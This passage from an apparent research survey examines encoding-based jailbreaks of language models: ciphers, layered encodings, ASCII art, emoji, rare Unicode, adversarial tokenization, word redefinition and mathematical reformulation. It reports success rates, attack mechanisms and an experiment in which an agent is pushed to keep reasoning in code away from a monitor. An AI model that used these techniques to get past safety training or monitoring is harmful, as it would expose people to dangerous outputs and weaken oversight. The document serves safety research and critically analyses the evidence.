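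Yuan and colleagues also measured whether the models could hold a conversation in each code. People read 50 replies per code and counted those that were natural and relevant. The results below are percentages for English requests about crime. A dash marks a code in which the model produced hardly any valid replies.

| Code | Valid replies, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Valid replies, GPT-4 | Unsafe replies, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Unsafe replies, GPT-4 |
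|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atbash | 0 | 24 | – | – |
| Morse code | 0 | 86 | – | 55.3 |
| Caesar cipher | 0 | 94 | – | 73.4 |
| ASCII | 48 | 100 | 37.2 | 68.3 |

Plain English requests produced no unsafe replies, and adding the harmful examples in plain English raised the unsafe reply rate to only 3.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.0% for GPT-4. Yuan and colleagues concluded that more powerful models give less safe replies in cipher.

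The paper's figures support a narrower claim. In ASCII, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unsafe replies 37.2% of the time but valid replies only 48% of the time, so about three-quarters of its valid replies were unsafe. For GPT-4 the share was about two-thirds. The two encodings that worked in Chinese show the same pattern more strongly. GPT-4 did worse overall because it could read the code much more often. The estimate is rough because the two percentages come from samples of different sizes, but it suggests that GPT-4 was if anything more careful than GPT-3.5 Turbo once it could read the code.

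Yuan and colleagues tested Claude 2 on a smaller scale. It gave valid replies in ASCII 96% of the time, and none were unsafe. Several open models, including Falcon with 180 billion parameters, could not converse in ASCII or the Caesar cipher at all.

The harmful examples accounted for much of the unsafe behavior, though how much varied by code. When Yuan and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, GPT-4's rate of unsafe replies fell from 68.3% to 2.0% in ASCII, from 73.4% to 25.6% in the Caesar cipher and from 55.3% to 39.7% in Morse code. ASCII alone hardly weakened GPT-4's refusals, but it led the model to imitate harmful examples that it did not follow in plain English.

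In another experiment, the examples, the request and the reply were all in plain language, but the prompt described the conversation as taking place in a cipher. GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 70.9% of the English requests about crime. When the researchers changed the description to name English instead, the rate dropped to 1.0%. Neither the effort of decoding nor unfamiliar text can explain the gap, because the text was in plain language both times. The description changed the kind of exchange GPT-4 appeared to be in. This is good evidence for the mistaken-context explanation, perhaps the best in the early work on ciphers.

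This evidence is limited because the effect also required the harmful examples; without them, the rate of unsafe replies was 3.0%. Results for other models ranged from no unsafe replies for the largest Llama 2 model to 70% for Falcon. Yuan and colleagues themselves suggest that the prompt evokes a "secret cipher" inside the model. A supporter of mismatched generalisation could also say that safety data contain few conversations that claim to be in code. But that would mean the described setting, rather than the text, lies outside the data, which is close to the explanation from mistaken context.

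### Ciphers that the prompt teaches

CipherChat worked only with codes that were in GPT-4's pretraining data. An alphabet that Yuan and colleagues invented failed even when they gave the model more than ten examples. Huang and colleagues showed, however, that later models could learn a newly invented cipher from the prompt alone and would then often answer harmful requests in it. More capable models generally complied in harder ciphers. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, confirmed this for some newer frontier models in small tests with reasoning switched off, although GPT 5.5 still mostly refused and older or smaller models produced gibberish.

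Developers cannot list every dangerous cipher in advance, because attackers can invent new ones. The alphabet alone can be rearranged in 26 factorial ways, or about 4 × 10²⁶, which is too many for any training set or filter to include an example of each.

Huang and colleagues also propose computational overload as an alternative explanation to mismatched generalisation. A model conversing in a hard code has to translate, compose an answer and judge whether the answer is safe, all with limited computation. If translation uses more of that computation, the model does everything else less well, including judging safety. They support this by showing that models' scores on a general knowledge test fell steadily as the cipher grew harder.

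The idea is plausible but incomplete, because it doesn't explain the CipherChat experiment without a cipher, in which GPT-4 had nothing to translate. It also predicts that as models improve and a given code gets easier for them, they should have computation to spare again and refuse more often, even if nobody adds that code to the safety data. The other accounts don't predict this.

### Harder codes and the limits of decoding

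If a jailbreak succeeds only when the model can read the request but doesn't refuse it, a harder code should help by making refusals rarer and hurt by making correct readings rarer. Huang and colleagues saw this in smaller models, where the easiest ciphers drew refusals, the hardest drew incoherent text and those in between drew harmful answers. Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Nguyen and colleagues who re-scored requests in rare languages, tested models that reason at length before answering. Their paper, *Three Minds, One Legend*, gives clearer figures because it measures how often a model recovered the original request as well as how often it answered.

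They began by sending 1,583 harmful requests to OpenAI's o4-mini in nine codes, one at a time. In eight of the codes, the model decoded at least 97.9% of the requests. It decoded 99.6% in a Caesar cipher, the family that includes ROT13, so Wei and colleagues' forecast about reading had come true within two years. Yet the jailbreaks succeeded only 15.8% to 27.5% of the time in these eight codes, so o4-mini read most of the requests without answering them.

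The exception was the Vigenère cipher, in which o4-mini recovered 44.9% of the requests and answered 15.2% of the total. That was the lowest success rate of the nine codes, but the model answered a third of the requests it could read, a larger share than in any of the easier codes. Vigenère ranks as the safest code by success rate only because the model had trouble decoding it.

Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues also report that 81.3% of the requests succeeded in at least one of the nine codes. This is much higher than the individual rates mostly because each request had nine chances to succeed. If the attempts were independent, about 89% of requests would be expected to succeed at least once at those rates.

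The main experiment applied codes one after another. For example, reversing each word of "bake bread" gives "ekab daerb", and ROT13 then turns that into "rxno qnreo". The model has to undo the codes in the opposite order. The experiment used 125 requests that o4-mini had rejected in all nine codes. The results below are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with randomly chosen codes. The last column divides the success rate by the recovery rate, which assumes that the model can answer only the requests it has recovered.

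| Layers | Requests recovered | Harmful answers | Harmful answers per recovered request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 1.6% | 2% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 53.6% | 54% |
| 3 | 91.6% | 65.6% | 72% |

The success rate declined from four layers onward. By six layers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recover only about half of the requests. Other models showed a similar pattern. With reasoning switched off, Claude's success rate peaked at two layers instead of three.

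Adding a second layer of encoding raised the success rate by 52 percentage points. The model read both one-layer and two-layer requests almost perfectly, so its understanding of the words can't have changed much. The choice of requests exaggerates the increase, since a request that one model refuses in every one-layer code is likely to be refused by another model too, but this can't plausibly explain a success rate of over 50% with two layers. Every prompt also included a fictional framing and decoding instructions, so the result can't be attributed to the cipher alone, but these additions had very little effect with one layer.

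Each of the accounts can explain the jump. Stacked codes are rarer than single ones, so they lie further from the safety data. They also take more work to decode, which may crowd out the safety judgement, and a message that must be decoded twice looks more like a puzzle. A side experiment is some evidence against the second explanation, overload. The researchers changed the prompt's layout to make decoding easier for Claude, and with one layer of code the recovery rate barely moved, from 98.0% to 99.2%. If overload had been suppressing refusals, an easier task should have brought some of them back, but the attack success rate rose from 1.6% to 19.8%.

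The best-known codes had become much less effective by then, at least on some models. On the same 125 requests, plain Base64 and plain ROT13 never succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and against o4-mini they succeeded 0% and 3.2% of the time. The rates for o4-mini are low partly because the researchers had picked requests that it refused, but that doesn't explain Claude's rates as easily. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 52.8% of the requests in Base64 and 45.6% in ROT13. All three models reason and can read these codes, so ability alone doesn't explain the difference. Developers' choices in safety training probably explain much of it, although these results don't prove that.

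### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak that gets past a refusal often makes the model's answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss of accuracy its name and a definition:

$$\text{jailbreak tax}=\frac{\text{normal accuracy}-\text{accuracy under the jailbreak}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

If a model normally answers 90% of questions correctly but only 60% under a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is one third, which is the drop of 30 percentage points divided by the original 90%.

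The jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, is difficult to measure on harmful requests because few people can judge whether instructions for making a weapon are correct. Nikolić and colleagues instead trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then applied jailbreaks. Some methods left accuracy almost unchanged, but one that uses a second model to keep rewriting the request reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%. Attacks with similar success rates could have very different taxes, and the tax was no smaller for larger models.

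None of their eight attacks was a cipher. The best evidence on ciphers comes from Anthropic. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which use ciphers. Most came from people who had tried to break Anthropic's safeguards, either for a bounty or as professional testers. The researchers applied each jailbreak to ordinary multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, mainly in biology, using ten styles of prompting and keeping the best score. They did the same without a jailbreak.

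Averaging the accuracy figures in the paper over the five benchmarks gives the following. Points are percentage points, and each column is rounded separately.

| Claude model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under jailbreaks | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 points | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 points | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 points | 18.6% |
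| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 points | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 points | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 points | 7.7% |

Haiku 4.5 has a relative loss of 33.1%, compared with 7.7% for Opus 4.6 when it reasons as long as it can. In absolute terms, the losses are 20.4 and 7.1 points. The loss clearly shrinks by either measure, but part of the improvement comes from the extra thinking rather than the better model. Without maximum thinking, Opus 4.6 has a relative loss of 11.4%, only slightly less than Opus 4.5.

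The remaining loss also varies widely across benchmarks, which the average doesn't show. On a benchmark about cloning DNA, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking drops from 97.0% to 73.2%, which accounts for two-thirds of its total loss in points. On the other four, the average relative loss is about 3.5%, and one of them has no loss at all. The cloning questions are long, so encoding them produces very long inputs, with a typical jailbreak adding nearly 16,000 tokens.

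Stronger models seem to lose less accuracy on encoded text mainly because they decode it better. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three of the models on one benchmark of graduate-level science questions and found a correlation of 0.793 between successful decoding and accuracy. In a simple linear model, differences in decoding would account for about 63% of the variation in accuracy. Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Base64 and Morse code barely reduced accuracy for the stronger models, while a few custom schemes, such as one based on keyboard positions, remained hard for all of them.

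The more tokens a jailbreak added, the more accuracy fell, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The loss had no significant relation to the probability a model assigned to the text, which is one measure of familiarity. Unfamiliar text may still weaken refusals, but Zhu and colleagues did not measure that here.

Jailbreaks lowered scores more on questions that call for reasoning than on questions that call for recall. Averaged over all the models, the relative loss was 21.8% on graduate-level science questions and 12.0% on biology questions that need little reasoning. The loss was much larger in an early test with an agent, which has to carry out a task over many steps. Nine jailbreaks cut the scores of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. Without further instructions, the agent decoded its task once and did the rest in plain text, where a monitor could read it. To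 prevent that, the researchers told it to keep thinking and writing in code, but it did so only part of the time. Morse code cut the agent's score by 60.7% and ROT13 by 1.7%. The Morse code result fits an earlier finding by Guo, Sleight and Roger that models reason poorly in ciphers they can translate accurately.

The tax would probably be larger in practice, because the models in this test saw the answer options in plain text even when the question was in cipher, and they could guess without decoding anything. Someone who wants step-by-step instructions in cipher gets neither advantage. On the four-option biology questions that need little reasoning, Haiku 4.5 fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, a relative loss of 33%. It lost 47% of its score above the 25% expected from guessing. Correcting for guessing in this way raises the strongest model's loss on those questions only from 2% to 3%, so it widens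 the gap between weak and strong models.

Zhu and colleagues found that larger models lose less performance when jailbroken, whereas Nikolić and colleagues found no such benefit. One likely reason is that the attacks differed. A cipher keeps every detail of the question, so a more capable model can recover all of it. A second model that rewrites the question may leave out a number or change the problem, and even a very capable target can't restore what is missing. This can't be the full explanation, because in some tests Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to leave the question itself alone and still found large losses. The models also differed. The largest that Nikolić and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, is much older than Opus 4.6. They compared sizes within one generation, while Zhu and colleagues compared models that also differed in training. Neither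 team tested the other's models, and Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a developer should not count on jailbroken answers being poor when arguing that a model is safe. They add that most of their 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so a jailbreak that preserves answer quality may still fail on the finished product. But an attacker who does get through loses less of that quality than before.

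In 2023, a code could jailbreak GPT-4 only if it was common enough for the model to have learned it and easy enough for the model to use. Later models can read more codes, learn new ones from a prompt and answer with fewer mistakes. Safety training must therefore cover more codes with each generation, especially those that the previous generation couldn't read, which developers have had the least reason to collect examples of. Adding Base64 examples to the training data may well stop attacks that use Base64, but it will protect against new ciphers only if the model learns to refuse based on what it has decoded.

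## Substituted symbols, characters and words

In a cipher, the model has to decode every word of the request. Other jailbreaks leave most of the request in plain English and disguise only the word that reveals it is harmful, such as the name of a weapon. A harmless example of this substitution is "How do I bake 🍞?" The model has little to decode and the request still looks like an ordinary question, so these cases help show how much refusal depends on single words.

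### Words drawn in characters

ASCII art makes pictures out of keyboard characters. The word "tea" might look like this:

```
*****  *****   ***
  *    *      *   *
  *    ****   *****
  *    *      *   *
  *    *****  *   *
```

The model receives the rows one after another as runs of asterisks and spaces, but the letters are visible only when the rows are lined up. In *ArtPrompt*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) replaced the words that marked 50 requests as harmful with drawings like this one. Five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, gave harmful answers to an average of 52% of the altered requests and 1% of the originals. An answer counted as harmful only if it received the highest harmfulness score.

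The models could barely read the ASCII art. GPT-4 did best, identifying 25% of single characters and 3% of strings of two to four characters. GPT-3.5 identified only about 0.1% of the strings, yet it was the most vulnerable of the five models, and the attack worked on it 78% of the time. Jiang and colleagues think that models infer the hidden word from the rest of the sentence, as a person could complete "How long should I steep my ___?" On this view, the model doesn't recognize the word that would make it refuse, but it recovers enough of the meaning to answer.

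If so, a model that can read the art should refuse more often. Jiang and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to read it, which raised its accuracy on single characters from 10% to 72%. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 72% to 64%, as predicted, but that is a difference of only four requests out of 50. The test was also weak because, at 72% accuracy per character, the model would read a four-letter word correctly only about 26% of the time. A model that could read whole words reliably might refuse much more often.

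### Emoji

In *When Smiley Turns Hostile*, Cui, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 520 harmful requests with emoji, and people then corrected the results. Some emoji replaced sensitive words, and others decorated the request so that it looked like a game or a riddle. GPT-4o gave extremely harmful answers to 65.8% of the rewritten requests and to none of the originals.

The emoji account for only part of the effect, because the rewriting changed other wording too. When Cui and colleagues turned the emoji back into words, GPT-4o's rate fell only to 14.0%. Across the seven models they tested, the rate averaged about 50% with emoji, 25% with the words put back and 1.5% for the original requests. Roughly half of the effect therefore came from the other changes. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the emoji added only ten percentage points.

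The models often interpreted the emoji correctly. In a separate test, Cui and colleagues replaced the sensitive words in 100 requests with emoji and asked four models whether the rewritten requests were harmful. The table shows those answers alongside the rates from the main experiment.

| Model | Recognised the harmful meaning when asked | Gave extremely harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65.8% |
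| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 28.5% |

The models that recognised more also gave more harmful answers. We would expect the opposite if failure to recognise the word were the whole problem. The pattern looks more like the one for ciphers, where a model has to understand a request to answer it. However, asking a model whether a message is harmful prompts it to look for harm, and it may not look as hard when someone simply asks for instructions.

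Cui and colleagues offer two reasons why a model might understand an emoji and still not refuse the request. First, GPT-4o and Llama 3 split over 97% of the emoji tested into several tokens, which have almost nothing in common with the tokens of the corresponding words. Safety training on the words may therefore carry over poorly to the emoji. Second, emoji often appear in pretraining text about scams, gambling and illegal downloads, which might make models more tolerant of such topics. The second reason is weak, because the plain words for these activities presumably appear in similar text, and models refuse requests that contain them.

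The decorative emoji come closer to testing mistaken context, because they are meant to make the exchange seem playful. On a subset of 50 requests, removing them lowered the rate of harmful answers by an average of about 4 percentage points across the seven models, while putting the sensitive words back lowered it by 18 points. For two of the models, removing the emoji made no difference. But GPT-4o still gave harmful answers to 40% of the requests when the emoji were kept and the sensitive words were put back, so a playful setting may have some effect of its own on that model.

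### Characters that people can't read

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes many rarely used symbols, such as Byzantine musical notation. Erziev (2025), in *À la recherche du sens perdu*, replaced every letter of a message with a rare symbol whose number contains the letter's own code. This method is a family of ciphers, but the result looks like random symbols rather than scrambled English. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with an encoded request to say "abracadabra" in 301 of the encodings without any hint. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 93, only 57 of which were among those 301. Erziev suspects that the way tokenisers split rare symbols leaves a trace of the original letters, but could not check this on closed models.

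Text of this kind must be extremely rare in safety data, so a simple version of mismatched generalisation predicts that refusals would collapse, but they mostly held. Harmful requests succeeded 40% of the time on GPT-4o mini, 10% on GPT-4o and 9% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even with several attempts per request and prompt instructions that discouraged refusal. Erziev found this resilience encouraging, but it may partly reflect the models' failure to understand the requests. The reading test used a two-word instruction, and a model that can read "say abracadabra" may lose track of a full sentence.

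### The same text in different tokens

Changing how the tokeniser divides a text into tokens is a cleaner test, because the characters stay the same. Llama 3's tokeniser normally splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but its list of tokens also includes "peng" and "uin". A sentence can be split in a vast number of ways, and although training normally uses only the standard split, the model can still understand the others. Zheng, Liu, Ahia and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, found that models trained to follow instructions kept up to 93.4% of their normal performance on randomly split text, which they appeared to treat as misspelt.

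Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, searched for token splits of a harmful request that made a model more likely to begin a helpful reply. They tested small versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 on three sets of requests and scored the answers from 0 to 1 with the StrongREJECT rubric. Scores rose for every model on every set. On the largest set, Llama 3's average rose from 0.023 to 0.275. The same splits also raised the share of those requests that the guard model LlamaGuard failed to flag, from 3.3% to 16.2%.

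The practical danger is limited because the attacker has to supply tokens directly, and a chatbot that accepts only text splits that text into tokens itself. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) adds that researchers have demonstrated the safety bypass only in English.

The result is more valuable as evidence about causes, because it is an almost pure case of mismatched generalisation. A person would see the same direct request in both versions, with no puzzle or game. Geh and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining is extensive enough for a word's meaning to spread to unusual splits of that word, while safety training is too small for refusal to spread as far.

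Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, found support for this inside OLMo 2. (This is not the Wolf who proved the theorem about prompts discussed earlier.) They trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests using the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt, where the signal for refusal is strong. It identified every harmful request in the standard tokens, but only 31.7% after the attack. Randomly splitting the same requests into equally many tokens reduced its accuracy to 60.3%, so unusual tokens caused much of the drop even without a search. The attack reduced the accuracy of a second classifier, which identified a request's topic, no more than random splitting did, so it had weakened the signal for refusal more than the model's representation of the topic.

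Wolf and colleagues trained the model further to respond to unusual splits as it did to the standard ones. Training on harmless requests alone reduced the attack's success rate from 40.0% to 31.5%, and adding harmful requests reduced it to between 2% and 4%. The training also protected against spelling mistakes, which it had not included. Eight random character changes raised the original model's rate of unsafe answers from zero to 19.5%, but the retrained models stayed at or below 1%. Refusal returned for the trained form and a similar one, as mismatched generalisation predicts.

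A defender of the mistaken-context explanation could reply that the model receives tokens rather than characters, and that odd tokens might suggest a different kind of exchange. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest this would be an exchange with someone who can't spell, but there is no obvious reason why a model should have learned to refuse bad spellers less often.

### A familiar word with a new meaning

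The disguise can also be an ordinary word. Suppose a user writes that Anna filled the lamp with water, that it began to whistle, and that she poured tea from it. If the user then asks how to remove limescale from a lamp, a capable model will explain how to clean a kettle. The prompt doesn't define "lamp", but the surrounding words make its meaning clear.

Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Representation Hijacking*, used this ability in a jailbreak called Doublespeak, in which a harmless word takes on the meaning of a harmful one. They reduced each of 520 requests to a single harmful idea, replaced it with a harmless word and added sentences that gave the word its new meaning. On Llama 3.3 70B, the average StrongREJECT score was 74%, compared with 28% for the direct requests. The average was 31% on GPT-4o, 16% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on o1. These percentages are average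 scores for the answers, not strictly the share of requests that succeeded.

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token, drawing on the tokens before it. At the first layer, the numbers for "lamp" reflect little more than the word itself. Later layers change the word's meaning by adding what the preceding text implies about it.

Yona and colleagues followed this process with a method called Patchscopes. They copied the numbers for the redefined word from one layer, inserted them into an unrelated prompt instructing the model to repeat a word, and measured which word it tended to produce. They repeated this for all 32 layers of a smaller Llama 3 model, averaging over 29 harmful requests. With numbers from the early layers, the model usually produced the innocent word, and with numbers from later layers, the harmful word became more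 likely. In the kettle example, the model would usually produce "lamp" at first, and "kettle" would become more likely in later layers.

### Does the model decide too early?

Yona and colleagues suspect that the refusal mechanism works mostly in the early layers, before the new meaning has formed. They compare this to a software bug in which someone can swap a file after a program checks it but before the program uses it. Their evidence for the timing comes from earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, which found that refusal in this model is easiest to control through a single direction in its activations at layer 12. At that layer, the redefined word still had its innocent meaning.

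The design of language models makes the idea plausible. At any layer, the end of the prompt can draw only on what the previous layer computed about earlier words. If the harmful meaning forms after layer 12, a decision at layer 12 can't use it. But the model may not finish making a decision at the layer where researchers can most easily change it. A change at layer 12 may work well because it affects all the later layers.

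The jailbreak had worked on all 29 requests, so there is no comparison with requests that the model refused. If timing determines whether the model refuses, the new meaning should have formed earlier in those requests, but Yona and colleagues do not report whether it did. They also did not make the meaning change sooner to see whether refusals returned, so their evidence is only a correlation between two layers in one model.

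Models sometimes refuse after understanding the substitution. Llama 3.3 refused a request that used "potato" to mean dieting and sought to promote dangerous habits. Claude Sonnet 4 answered a harmful request and then added that it could not give such instructions. A model can evidently object to a meaning it recognizes late, at least once it has started writing.

Research on ordinary words also casts some doubt on the idea that refusal is decided early. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took pairs of words, one harmful and one neutral, added each to the same prompts, and tracked how the model's activations differed. Qwen3.5 4B recognised the harmful word early, but components in the late layers produced 73% of the resulting shift towards refusal. If Llama 3 worked the same way, its refusal mechanism would still be active when the redefined word took on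 its harmful meaning. This is far from certain, since the models differ and the words in this study kept their usual meanings.

Yona and colleagues offer a second explanation, which fits some of their results better. The word may carry both meanings at once, with enough of the harmful one for the model to answer but too little to trigger a refusal. In a large Gemma 3 model, a few examples redefining the word were enough to get harmful answers, while more examples led to more refusals. We would expect this if extra examples strengthened the harmful meaning. An early check could explain the result only if the examples also made the harmful meaning form sooner.

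One of their harmless examples shows such a mixture. They gave ChatGPT sentences about baking, slicing and decorating a "zebra", then asked how to make one, and it produced a recipe for a striped cake.

### A missed word or a mistaken context?

Models' refusals depend on individual words. Zhang and colleagues replaced the most telling word in harmful requests with a milder synonym that kept the meaning, and refusal rates in eight open models fell by 8 to 23 percentage points. For a quarter of the requests, no synonym kept the meaning without sounding harmful.

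Alarming words still affect refusal less than harmful content does. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* compared harmful and harmless requests with and without alarming words, using 120 of each type. In its statistical model, harmful content multiplied the odds of refusal by about 167, and an alarming word by about 9. A model that understands a harmful request should therefore usually refuse it even when the wording is mild. Most of the substitutions in this section make the wording milder but also disguise the word that carries the harmful content, so the model may find little to refuse until it recovers that word.

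ASCII art is the clearest case of models missing a word, since they could hardly read it. Emoji are harder to classify. GPT-4o usually interpreted them correctly when asked, and the playful decoration may have changed the context it inferred, but replacing the sensitive words mattered more. Unusual tokens fit neither explanation well, because the model still largely recognizes the subject and nothing in the text suggests a different context.

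Doublespeak uses context to change what a word means, as in the sentences about Anna's lamp, whereas the mistaken-context explanation is about a model misjudging what kind of exchange it is in. The user is still plainly asking for instructions, but the model might treat the odd sentences as a word game. An experimenter could test this by keeping the sentences and stating the word's intended meaning in a note. The model should then refuse if it had only missed the meaning, and keep answering if it took the exchange for a game.

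## Requests rewritten as mathematics, logic or code

A mathematical problem suggests a particular kind of exchange much more clearly than a few emoji do. Training data contains huge numbers of textbook exercises and exam papers, and a refusal hardly ever follows one. If refusal depends on the context a model infers, restating a harmful request as a mathematical problem should disguise it especially well. It often does, but the restatement also changes several other things, so it is hard to establish why the disguise works.

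### A picnic in sets and conditions

Suppose someone asks a model to plan a picnic for four people, with no nuts and nothing that needs cooking. A mathematician could restate the request like this. Let *F* be the set of foods in a shop, with *N* ⊆ *F* the foods that contain nuts and *C* ⊆ *F* the foods that need cooking. Find a set *M* ⊆ *F* that provides at least four portions and satisfies

$$M\cap N=\varnothing,\qquad M\cap C=\varnothing$$

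The symbol ⊆ means "is part of", and the two equations mean that *M* has no food in common with *N* or *C*. Any solution is a menu, so a model that solves the problem has done most of the planning.

The new version is an exercise rather than a request for help, and it no longer contains the word "picnic". The rewriting also changed the request slightly by dropping the fact that people will eat the food outdoors, so four tubs of ice cream would satisfy every condition.

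A simpler method adds notation to the text without reformulating it. "Plan ∀ a picnic ∑ for four people" contains two mathematical symbols, but there is nothing to solve and every word is still readable. A short program can add this surface notation, whereas a deep reformulation requires a person or a second model, called a helper.

### MathPrompt

The best-known attack based on deep reformulation is MathPrompt. In *Jailbreaking Large Language Models with Symbolic Mathematics*, Bethany, Nolazco Flores and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to turn 120 harmful requests into problems that combined set theory, algebra and logic. On average, the target models gave harmful answers to 73.6% of the problems, compared with about 1% of the plain requests. Rates on the problems ranged from 65.8% to 87.5% across individual models.

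The paper counts 13 models, but this includes two Gemini models twice, once with Google's adjustable safety filters on and once with them off. Switching the filters off added only one successful request for Gemini 1.5 Pro and nine for Gemini 1.5 Flash. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 73.6% figure is now mainly of historical interest.

To explain the result, Bethany and colleagues measured how far the encoded prompts were from the originals. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists *u* and *v* is

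$$\cos\theta=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity between a request and its mathematical version was 0.27. Bethany and colleagues concluded that the encoding fundamentally changes how a language model represents the request.

That conclusion goes well beyond the measurement. The numbers came from a small, separate embedding model, not from the models under attack, which must have recovered much of the original meaning to answer the requests. There was also no comparison with harmless requests. The picnic problem might score about 0.27 against the plain request for a picnic too, and the figure would then show only that a small embedding model represents mathematics and prose differently.

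### Six encodings compared

Haoyu Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, tested whether mathematical jailbreaks work because of the notation or because the request is reformulated. (A different Zhang, Boyuan, wrote *Which Words a Model Fears* with the same two co-authors.) In three of their six encodings, a helper model rewrote each request as a problem in set theory, formal logic or quantum mechanics. In the other three, a simple program added only surface notation. It presented pieces of the request as terms of a sum or as events in a conditional probability, or scattered symbols through the text.

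They used 159 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, with GPT-5 Nano as the judge. On HarmBench, the success rate was 46.3% for reformulated requests, 11.0% for requests with surface notation and 10.0% for plain requests. These averages cover different sets of models because the researchers tried surface notation on only four of the eight. The next table uses only those four: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B.

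| Form of the request | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Set theory problem | 60.4% | 70.8% |
| Formal logic problem | 59.4% | 66.3% |
| Quantum mechanics problem | 48.9% | 55.5% |
| Pieces in a sum | 15.4% | 11.3% |
| Scattered symbols | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Pieces in a conditional probability | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Plain | 8.0% | 5.8% |

On these four models, the HarmBench averages are 56.2% for deep reformulation, 11.0% for surface notation and 8.0% for plain requests. In this like-for-like comparison, the gap between reformulation and surface notation is 45 percentage points, up from 35.

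On HarmBench, surface notation lowered Claude's rate of harmful answers from 10.7% to 1.5% but doubled the average for the other three models from 7.1% to 14.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that surface notation works no better than no encoding, which is roughly true only when all four models are averaged together. The smaller figures also aren't very stable. Sending an encoded prompt twice in a row usually changed the success rate by less than five points, but for Llama 3 with scattered symbols it raised the HarmBench rate from 6.9% to 20.1%.

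All eight models received the reformulated requests. The table averages the three kinds of problem.

| Model | HarmBench, reformulated | HarmBench, plain | JailbreakBench, reformulated | JailbreakBench, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 56.4% | 12.6% | 62.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 23.5% | 6.9% | 42.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 24.3% | 2.5% | 41.7% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.9% | 4.4% | 69.7% | 4.0% |
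| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.6% | 16.4% | 66.7% | 11.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.9% | 10.7% | 62.7% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.7% | 4.4% | 61.7% | 3.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 35.7% | 22.0% | 40.3% | 12.0% |

On HarmBench, GPT-5's rate was less than half that of GPT-4o mini. Zhang and colleagues infer that newer models are more robust, but this holds only for OpenAI's models. Gemini 3 Flash did no better than Gemini 2.0 Flash overall. A filter also blocked some requests about biology and weapons before they reached GPT-5. Reformulation multiplied GPT-5's HarmBench rate by about ten, compared with four and a half for GPT-4o mini. OpenAI seems to have improved refusal of plain requests more than refusal of disguised ones, though GPT-5's rate on plain requests represents only four requests. Vicuna's low rates on reformulated requests probably reflect weak mathematical ability, since it was the least safe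 of the eight models on plain requests.

### What the comparison leaves open

These results suggest that strange-looking text is not enough to get past a refusal. Requests with symbols scattered through them must be very rare in safety data, yet the models still refused most of them. The mistaken-context explanation easily accounts for this, because a request with a few symbols in it still looks like a request, whereas one rewritten as a set theory problem looks like an exercise.

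The surface encodings are a weak test of notation, though, because they leave the original words in place. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, replaced the words completely, using a fixed letter substitution and no helper. Gemini 3 Flash learned the substitution from examples in the prompt. Its accuracy on three ordinary benchmarks stayed within 7.3 points of normal, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose from zero to 12.0%. Notation alone can evidently be enough to jailbreak a model when it hides the words, so Zhang and colleagues showed only that adding notation does little while the words stay readable.

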